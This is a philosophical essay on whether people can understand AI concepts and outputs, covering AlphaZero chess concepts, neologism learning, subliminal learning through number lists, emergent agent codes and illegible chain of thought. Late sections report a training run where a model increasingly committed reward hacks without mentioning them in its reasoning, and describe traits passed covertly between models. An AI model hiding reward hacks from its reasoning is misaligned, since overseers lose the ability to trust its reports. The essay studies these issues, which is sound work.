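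Denson's use of Davidson has a problem. Davidson starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, but Denson thinks that language models don't hold anything true. Anyone who accepts both this and Davidson's view that speech requires belief should conclude that models don't speak at all. Denson wants to keep Davidson's conclusion about a shared world without the link between speech and belief that supports it. Denson could appeal to quasi-beliefs, which would let an interpreter treat a model as accepting some sentences and rejecting others. Denson could also rely on the history of the words, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, but then the conclusion would no longer depend much on Davidson's argument.

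In her reply, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi maintains that language models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to "the world". She thinks a structuralist version of Kant's theory explains them better than Denson's preferred account, which draws on Jean-Paul Sartre.

Part of this disagreement seems to come from the difference between a model's processing and its outputs. Denson points out that turning text into vectors and back is no more translation than brain activity leading someone to speak. A model could therefore organise its vectors in a way that has no human counterpart and still write sentences about the sea. If those sentences get their meaning from the history of their words, "sea" refers to the sea, even if nothing inside the model does. Fazi could be right that the model has an inner world of its own, and its outputs could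 still be legible.

Denson's case for a shared world is strongest for models that learned from human writing and write for human readers. It is much weaker for a system that learned mainly from sensor readings or its own experiments, because no human speakers would have connected its signals to things people talk about.

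## Can people learn concepts that an AI has and they lack?

If a system sorts things into categories that English can't express, nobody can translate its outputs into English as it stands. Cappelen and Dever think people might still come to understand such outputs through bridging, which means finding a human concept close enough to the system's, or through integration, which means adding the system's concept to our own.

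### Bridging

People often communicate using concepts that match only roughly. Two friends who talk about Aristotle probably associate slightly different things with the name, but the conversation works as long as the differences are small. Partial overlap can also be enough. A written description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows but still tells the reader something true about it. An AI's content might similarly combine a familiar part with something we have no words for, or it might be a coarser version of a content we already have.

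Bridging is harder when the two contents are of different kinds. Someone who says "ouch" expresses a pain without describing it, so the word is neither true nor false. It therefore differs in meaning from "I am in pain", which can be true or false. But a listener who treats "ouch" as "I am in pain" will seldom go wrong. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for such matches by asking what a content does for the system, and then finding one of ours that does nearly the same thing.

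They also imagine an AI that draws maps and is free to redesign its methods. It gives up ordinary geometry, mixes distances with times and political relations, and uses symbols that each make sense only in relation to all the others. Its maps might eventually mean nothing to us, but a traveller might still notice that places close together on the map are usually quick to travel between, and could use that much of it.

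How closely an AI's concept must match ours depends on what we want to use the match for. Cappelen and Dever consider the order never to injure a human being. A system without the concept of injury can't follow this order as we understand it, so they suggest looking for a concept the system does have that depends on facts about human flourishing. A rough match is fine for a chat about Aristotle, but here someone could get hurt in the cases where one concept applies and the other doesn't.

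### Integration

Coining a word for a machine's concept seems to be the easiest way to adopt it, but this achieves very little. Suppose a system flashes a red light at certain things, and nobody can see what they have in common. We could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the word's meaning includes a reference to the system. It is like defining "zorp" as whatever an undeciphered sign in Linear A means.

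They think we want metasemantic deference, in which "gloobish" means the feature itself and the system matters only to how the word came to have that meaning. If the feature is an unknown disease, "gloobish" would be a name for that disease, just as "measles" is a name for one, and its meaning would not involve any machine or red light.

It is less clear how to bring this about. People defer to a doctor about the meaning of "arthritis" partly because they think she knows more than they do, but an AI system may not know anything in that sense. If the system's contents come from its causal interactions, we might acquire them by interacting with it for long enough. If they come from conventions of truthfulness, the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

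But even successful metasemantic deference might leave us ignorant. Like the student who could refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, we could refer to a disease without being able to recognise a case of it. To learn a concept in a useful sense, people also have to be able to apply it to new examples, which experiments can test.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine idea that people lacked comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and players still discuss the move.

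Experts knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, because engineers had built it for that and the rules of Go define winning. But they couldn't see how this move would help.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo recognised some general pattern on the board that people have not yet worked out. The move could also have come from calculating many continuations of that one position, with no general idea behind it. It is hard to tell which from a single move. It would also be hard to learn the idea from one move, because a student wouldn't know which features of the position mattered, so a good teacher would show several positions that call for the same idea.

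### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could nevertheless read many human chess concepts from the network's activity. Such programs may resemble human players less in their deeper layers, however. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts like control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in the deeper layers this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

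In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

The researchers first looked for evidence that AlphaZero had concepts people lack. They ran positions from its games and from human games through its network, and counted how many independent directions the network's activity varied in. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The positions were about equally varied by the same measure, so the difference seems to come from how the network processed them.

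To find particular concepts, they used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. At each step of a continuation, the activity in a layer is a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. Here v · z means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Weights that satisfy this condition pick out something that the preferred plan has at least as much of as the rejected one, such as active pieces. (If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is the other way round.) Positions where the same weights separate good plans from bad ones then serve as examples of the concept.

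Most candidates found in this way were of little use. Some were familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts as well as AlphaZero's games could.

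The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept at each of three stages. First, they tried to solve the puzzles. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without explanations or names for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

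| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles given to the grandmasters, White can develop a bishop to a good square, and the grandmaster chose this move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and ends up with the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

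In another puzzle for the same concept, White offers a pawn near its own king to open the board. The grandmaster called this "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles, but solved two of four new ones after studying the concept. Even the researchers find it hard to say what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term ends, but warn that such descriptions may not capture it fully.

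In Cappelen and Dever's terms, the description is a bridge made from familiar chess ideas, while learning from the puzzles is closer to integration. From the examples, the grandmaster seems to have learned something that nobody could put into words. People learn a lot this way. Most of us can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to say what is distinctive about it.

The evidence that the players learned these particular concepts comes from only four people, whose scores did improve. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this uneven. With the larger error, the gain would still be unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain than the reported error suggests.

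A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such players look for unusual ideas anyway. They could have tested it by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They made a similar comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with people. That version improved much more when it trained on examples of a concept than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. So the study shows that grandmasters can learn something from AlphaZero in a short time, but it gives weaker evidence that they learned the thirteen concepts.

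### Teaching new words to a language model

Schut and colleagues could teach concepts without words because chess players are used to learning from puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues think people will generally need new words for machine concepts, since words are easy to combine. Someone who has the word "house" can talk about houseboats and courthouses, which would be very awkward if they had to use a paragraph each time instead of the word.

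They consider the objection that our existing vocabulary is enough because we can always give a longer description. They accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be cumbersome. That is a good reason to coin words. But if some description in English is always available, no machine concept is alien in the strict sense.

A new word can also discourage people from assuming too much. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment. They say that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. If such a name only points at the machine, it is rather like "gloobish".

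Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further by asking a model to explain what a new word meant. They gave Gemma, a small language model from Google, a new word with its own starting vector, called an embedding, and put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They paired these requests with answers of a certain kind, such as one-sentence answers, and adjusted only the new embedding until the word tended to produce such answers.

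They did this for seven kinds of answer, with 2,100 training examples for each, and tested the words on 100 new questions. Then they asked Gemma what each word meant. It could often give a relevant definition, though its training had included none. For a word trained on wrong answers, for instance, its definition was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A model might make up a definition, so the researchers checked each one by putting it into the request in place of the new word. The scores below show how far this moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. At 100 per cent, Gemma matched the examples, and above that it went further.

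| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Often uses the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well on average, though a stronger model, Gemini, put them together from Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

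But this test measures how a description affects a model, not whether a person can learn the concept from it. The description for wrong answers calls for a tone that is either enthusiastic and slightly confused or unhelpful and brief, and it includes a random word or string of characters as a possible reply. These instructions made Gemma's answers even worse than the training examples. A person reading them would probably not guess that the original concept was simply an incorrect answer.

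When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had been trained to associate with one-sentence answers, its list included an odd one, "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened the replies of a version of Gemini, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

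Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because people wouldn't expect it to mean "brief". The name is a little misleading, since anyone who has read about the experiment knows what the word does and can use it. People couldn't have worked out its effect from their knowledge of English, but they could discover it by trying the word and counting sentences.

Most of these experiments teach human concepts to a machine. The researchers already knew what a short or flattering answer was, so they could recognise a good definition of one. Two of their experiments come closer to teaching people a concept the machine has. In the earlier paper, they trained a word on the answers of Gemma's that Gemma itself rated highest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" this,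 it often refused to answer, and the average was 3.2. People can learn from this that Gemma rates its own refusals low, which is a modest discovery about its idea of quality.

In the later paper, the researchers trained a new word on answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than to an ordinary answer. People have no everyday concept for such answers. With the new word, Gemma produced them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it only saw five examples in the request. This shows that one model can learn something about another's preferences from a word. The researchers did not test whether people could learn to recognise the same answers.

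### Detectors that no physicist would have drawn

Machines can present people with unfamiliar objects as well as unfamiliar words. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer search to design instruments for detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. The existing LIGO detectors split a laser beam and send it down two four-kilometre arms at right angles to each other. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts, which alters the light where the beams meet again.

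Mirrors and lasers can be arranged in far too many ways to try one by one. Krenn and colleagues instead simulated a grid of beam splitters with mirrors around each one. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program could turn one layout into another by gradually adjusting numbers. Even a three-by-three grid had up to 187 of these numbers. Their program, Urania, started from thousands of different settings, changed them to make the simulated detector more sensitive, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

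Urania found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same task. The best design for observing the aftermath of a collision between neutron stars was on average about four times as sensitive. A detector with four times the range covers 64 times the volume of space, so it could detect many more such collisions. These comparisons come from a simulator, and nobody would build the designs exactly as Urania produced them.

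The physicists knew the purpose of the designs because they had chosen it, but they had difficulty seeing how the designs worked. Krenn and colleagues first simplified them. They set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective and kept the change if it barely reduced the sensitivity. They removed unnecessary gaps, and where several mirrors together only shifted the timing of the light, they replaced them with a single mirror that did the same. Most of the lasers turned out to be unnecessary.

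Many of the simplified designs shared an unusual layout. LIGO splits one laser beam at the corner where its arms meet, while Urania's designs often shine separate lasers into the arms from the side. This layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, but it can use weaker lasers. The design for general use needs two 36-watt lasers, compared with one 152-watt laser in Voyager.

The design for detecting exploding stars was stranger. It includes a pair of mirrors weighing only ten grams each, inside a ring of other mirrors. Krenn and colleagues suspected that light pushing on the small mirrors strengthened the signal. When they reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, most of the signal disappeared. They concluded that the pressure of the light makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding only a little noise. This was a new version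 of the optical spring, an effect physicists already knew from detectors like LIGO.

This is bridging at its most successful, because a familiar concept needed only some stretching to fit the new case. But Krenn and colleagues explain only three designs in detail. They have published the rest in an online collection, which they call a zoo, for other physicists to study. Even among the three, the explanation of the neutron star detector covers a simplified version that is only half as sensitive as Urania's original, so it leaves out whatever accounts for the rest of the original's performance.

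Urania produced these unexplained designs by adjusting numbers to raise a score, so they don't express concepts that Urania has and physicists lack. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no neural network in which one could look for a concept of an optical spring, and it doesn't need that concept to raise the score. The designs show that people can discover a principle in something a machine made, even if the machine never represented that principle.

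### What made learning possible

In the chess and detector cases, people knew what the machine was aiming at, so they knew what a good explanation would have to explain, namely why White is winning or why the signal is so strong. But knowing the aim is not enough by itself. Everyone knew it in the case of move 37 too, and no convincing account of the general idea, if there was one, followed.

Being able to try out variations seems to matter more. Krenn and colleagues could make the mirrors heavier and see what happened. The grandmasters had several positions for each concept and could attempt new ones after seeing the solutions. Hewitt and colleagues could put "lack" into a request and count the sentences in the response. Testing also exposes false successes. When Krenn and colleagues measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced detectors that worked very well, but only at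 those frequencies. They could fix this because they knew what they wanted the score to measure.

A shared vocabulary helps, but it may not need to include the new concept or anything very close to it. The grandmasters had no names for what they were learning, but they already knew how to read a position and follow a long plan. A beginner would have learned little from the same puzzles. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters for this reason, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can do alone.

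Cappelen and Dever's system that links hospital patients, migratory birds and high pressure is a harder case, because no field of expertise covers all three. Still, researchers could ask for more examples, guess which things the system would pick next, and check. If their guesses became reliable, they would have good evidence that they were learning its category, even before they could describe it.

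None of these cases identifies a concept that people can't learn. The grandmasters' scores fell on two concepts, but each stage had only four puzzles, so one bad guess could explain a fall. The AlphaZero study was also unlikely to find an unlearnable concept, because it discarded candidates that a weaker version of the program could not learn. Its success is therefore little evidence about the concepts it discarded. Better evidence of a human limit would be a concept that another machine learns easily from examples, while experts with the same examples and plenty of time never do better than guessing. Even this might only show that examples are a bad way for people to learn it.

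Such a failure could also mean that people have the concept but can't apply it unaided. Nobody can tell by looking that a 300-digit number is prime, but a computer can check quickly. We don't conclude that mathematicians lack the concept of a prime number, because they can define it and write the program that checks. Some of AlphaZero's concepts may be like this, if they depend on more features of a position than a player can track during a game. A grandmaster might then understand such a concept and still need the program to apply it.

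## Can an output carry something that only machines can use?

AlphaZero can use a concept to win even when a grandmaster can't apply it. Machines may also be able to use outputs that look meaningless to people. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a language model on lists of numbers written by another model, and it picked up that model's favourite animal. The lists may contain a message about animals that people can't read, or they may contain no message, since an output can reliably affect its audience without meaning anything.

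### Smoke and sentences

Spots on a child's skin can mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, pointed out that "mean" works differently in the two cases. If the child turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But if the bus has empty seats, the three rings still meant that it was full, and the conductor made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural.

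Natural meaning depends on causes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, smoke means fire because fire causes smoke. What people can learn from a natural sign also depends on what they already know, so a doctor may recognize measles from spots that mean nothing to a parent.

According to Grice, non-natural meaning depends on a particular kind of intention. Suppose someone wants Mr X to believe that his wife is having an affair. A photograph of her with another man would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he realises that someone drew it to tell him something. Grice thought the drawing has non-natural meaning and the photograph does not. He also required that recognising the intention give the audience a reason to respond. If a man automatically blushes whenever he recognises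 a certain grunt, the grunt means nothing, because it causes the blush without giving him a reason for it.

Information is what a thing naturally indicates, and content is what a sentence means. The same output can have both. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments which display information in words blur Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. For example, the words "low fuel" on a dashboard light mean that the fuel is low, but if the sensor is broken, the light may indicate only a loose wire. An interpreter needs a translation to get the content. Getting the information doesn't take a translation, but it does require knowing what produced the output.

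### Learning to love wolves from numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
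3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a second copy, the student, on these answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

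The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of extra weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the standing instruction that began every training example, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Without this instruction, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

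### Why the starting point matters

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Suppose its preference for wolves depends on a alone, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Something then raises the teacher's a to 1, so its numbers now reflect a total of 1. Training the student to write the same numbers adjusts its weights until they also add up to 1. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training changes them equally, and the student ends up with ½ for each. Its preference for wolves is now half as strong as the teacher's, though its training data had nothing to do with wolves. In a differently organised student, the numbers might depend on b and some third weight, and learning to copy them would leave a unchanged.

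Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction if it starts from the same weights as the teacher, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). An instruction to love wolves doesn't change the teacher's weights, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research finding that it has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the teacher's activations. In training, the student learns to add a similar list to its own activations.

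Tang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small models that differ in known ways, to test how much the starting point matters. They counted a run as a success if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from a model with no such preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
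|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of their training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These results suggest that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't required, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. Even the last row shows far more successes than chance would produce, and some preferences also passed between Pythia and a different family of models. Perhaps models trained on similar human text learn some similar associations between numbers and animals. Tang and colleagues also found subliminal learning when they trained all of a small model's weights, so LoRA isn't necessary either.

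### Do the numbers mean anything?

By Grice's standard, the numbers have no content. The teacher produced them when asked to continue a list, and there is no sign that it was trying to tell the student anything. The change in the student also didn't depend on its recognising such an attempt. The student is more like the man who blushes at a grunt. An engineer might deliberately use such numbers to make a model favour wolves, but they would still have no content by Grice's standard. In one of his examples, someone throws a pound note out of the window to get a greedy man to leave the room. The act has a purpose, but it doesn't tell the man to leave.

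People who reject Grice's theory can reach the same conclusion for other reasons. Something with content about wolves could be wrong about them, and it is hard to see how the list "412, 533, 654" could be. If the teacher turned out to have no preference for wolves, we would conclude that the list had some other cause, not that it was false. On a teleological theory, the numbers might have content if some process had selected them because they pass on preferences, but no process did.

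The signal is also unlike a sentence because random numbers drawn to match a frequency table can carry part of it. Few messages would survive if someone replaced their words with such draws. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then took lists from an ordinary model and replaced every number with a random draw that matched those frequencies. In Pythia models, students trained on the random lists acquired between 40 and 92 per cent of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced. In OLMo, another model family, they acquired only 5 to 36 per cent.

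In some other models, shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so their order must matter. But that isn't enough to give the numbers content either, since the notches on a key also have to be in the right order and they don't describe the door.

Number sequences can pass on more than a favourite animal from a teacher model to a student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student learned to answer in French after a female name, from sequences that contained neither names nor French. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the effect can be imprecise. When a teacher has a favourite colour, the student's liking for a related colour sometimes rises more than its liking for the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that when the student of an owl-loving teacher starts to name owls, it may have acquired the preference or only the concept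 of an owl.

Even here, it is not quite true that only machines can use the output, because the numbers carry information about the teacher that people can extract with the right tools. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that identifies the teacher's trait from its numbers by automatically searching for a suitable prompt. People who use this method are like the doctor who knows what the spots indicate.

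### Codes that agents invent

Codes that artificial agents develop to cooperate have a better claim to content. Researchers usually study them with signalling games, which go back to David Lewis. In a typical game, one agent sees a card and sends a symbol. The other agent sees only the symbol and must pick the matching card, and both earn a reward if it succeeds. The symbols mean nothing at first, but training reinforces the choices that earn rewards, and the agents gradually develop a code.

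These symbols can be wrong. If the agents use "ka" for red cards and the sender produces it for a blue one, the receiver will pick the wrong card. Training also preserved "ka" because it tracked red cards, so it has the kind of function that teleological theories require. In the simplest games, however, nothing settles whether "ka" means "the card is red" or "pick a red card", just as the same shopping list could be a shopper's plan or a detective's record of what the shopper bought.

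Human languages are compositional, so the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. If the cards show ten shapes in ten colours, a compositional code needs only twenty symbols, one for each shape and each colour, while a code with a separate symbol for each card needs a hundred. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) cites research suggesting that compositional codes develop only if agents have to distinguish many things and need a code that is easy to learn. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents with too much memory capacity can just memorise a symbol for everything.

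*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier study, which found that compositional codes didn't help agents handle new cases but were easier for new listeners to learn, even when the listeners' networks were built differently. People are also new listeners with a very different design, so compositional codes may be easier for them to learn too.

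Researchers still disagree about how closely these codes resemble human language. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that their agents used the longest messages for the most common items, whereas people tend to use short words for common things. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni trained agents to communicate about photographs and then showed them images of random noise. The agents still communicated successfully, so their symbols probably didn't mean anything like "dog" or "chair", and looking for familiar objects would not have helped a human translate them.

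Most of these agents were small networks that learned by changing their weights. Language models can play the same games with fixed weights, adapting only through their memory of earlier rounds. *From Signals to Structure* suggests that how such agents store memories may determine whether they coordinate at all. Because these models have already been trained on English, their codes are weaker evidence of how a language could arise from nothing.

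Experimenters have a large advantage in decoding any of these codes because they know the rules of the game and can see every card. Someone who intercepted the symbols without knowing about the cards would be much closer to a scholar trying to read Linear A, a script that remains undeciphered.

### Reasoning that stops making sense

Reasoning models are language models that write at length before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so the model can use it to keep track of intermediate results. In 2025, Arun Jose reported that the text is sometimes unreadable. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had an average illegibility score of 4.30 on a set of difficult science questions, and 29.4 per cent of the examples scored above 7.

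Some of this gibberish may have had little to do with R1's reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran Jose's code and changed only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score fell to 2.30, no example scored above 5, and the model got more answers right. This suggests that much of the original gibberish came from the way the first company ran the model. If so, that part of the text was noise and had no hidden meaning to find.

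The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 is harder to dismiss. It includes phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and in some tests the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as it does on the web. In a discussion of the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant compares reasoning from before a model's safety training to hurried notes on a phone, which make sense to the person who wrote them. Another suggests that the model's language drifted because nothing in training kept it close to ordinary English. On either view, the words could have a meaning that a patient reader might learn.

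A third possibility is that the strange words do nothing. This seems the most plausible explanation for the repetitions, since saying the same thing many times would serve no purpose even in a very compact shorthand. Participants in the discussion report that the repetitions mostly appeared after o3's safety training, while earlier versions used new words and gave existing words new meanings without the repetitions. The oddities may therefore have more than one cause.

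Evidence from a later OpenAI model is also mixed. About 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, so anyone who knew the language could read them. But they were more common when the model's reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops.

### Shorthand or filler?

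Meaningless text can help a language model answer questions. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found a smaller benefit in Kimi K2.5, a recent Chinese reasoning model. With filler text, its accuracy rose from 39 to 48 per cent on questions that required combining two facts, and from 31 to 46 per cent on systems of equations.

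The dots can't be a code because they are all the same. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that the model's activations at those positions contain the intermediate results, and that researchers can recover them. The information is therefore inside the model, not in its output.

Ordinary-looking reasoning may work in a similar way. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. Quanta Magazine reports that his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the company's models reason as a human would. The findings on small models may not apply to the best current ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI publishes only a rewritten summary of its models' reasoning.

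Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer three tests that could help. They remove the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with irrelevant text of the same length, and see how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer. The results to expect are roughly these:

| What the reasoning text is | Remove it | Reword it | Replace it with irrelevant text |
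|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | Less likely | Little change | Less likely |
| A private code | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Filler | Less likely | Little change | Little change |
| An explanation added afterwards | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Each test gives a score. For removal, if p is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and q is its probability without, the score is

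(ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q).

The score is 0.91 if removing the reasoning reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and 0 if removing it makes no difference. Liu and colleagues checked the tests on models they had trained to have each of the faults, and the results distinguished the three faults.

It is hard to test text that nobody understands by rewording it, because the new version has to keep the same meaning. The answer might become less likely only because the paraphrase is bad. Dependence on exact wording also doesn't prove that there is a code, since paraphrasing can destroy the signal in subliminal learning too. It would be better evidence of shorthand if people could learn what "overshadow" contributes in some of o3's reasoning and then correctly predict what it contributes elsewhere.

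Words can have content even when a model uses them only as filler. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning text, which people read as English, from reasoning tokens, which are the same symbols viewed as carrying the state of a computation from one step to the next. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that these tokens need not have any meaning that people can interpret, and that any they seem to have may be a coincidence of the training data. But if words get their meaning from their history, "carry the 1" still means carry the 1, even when the model would have done as well with dots in its place. People could then understand the phrase, but its meaning would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

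### Readable text that leaves something out

Readers can easily mistake clear reasoning for a record of what a model did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns against this, and Claude's claim to have carried the 1 is a simple example. Google reported another in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes the company's safety work on its new model. To estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning, Google looked for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) in an existing run that had used such training.

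Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that training on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less.

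As training went on, readers could infer less from the model's failure to mention a hack. At first, someone who relied on the model to mention its hacks would have missed about one in nine, and by the end more than one in three. These figures give no reason to think that the reasoning became harder to understand or contained more false statements. If the model wrote that it would copy the expected answer into its code, those words meant the same at the end of training as at the beginning. In Grice's terms, training on the reasoning weakened the text's natural meaning but left its non-natural meaning unchanged. Similarly, if fires gave off less smoke, a clear sky would be weaker evidence that nothing was burning.

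## Should AI systems be required to keep their outputs legible?

A model can cheat without mentioning it and still write clear English, so requiring readable outputs would not expose the cheating. Anyone who wants to require legibility has to say what should be legible. Lucie's lender, for example, might have to make clear what its system concluded about her, why the system reached that conclusion, or what the system was aiming at.

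### What Lucie loses without it

Suppose the system gives Lucie a score of 550 and the lender turns her down. If nobody can tell her what 550 means, she has nothing to dispute. If she is told it means she is likely to default, she can dispute that, but to show it is wrong she needs to know what information the system used. It may have counted a debt that belongs to another woman with the same name, in which case a letter from the creditor would prove the mistake.

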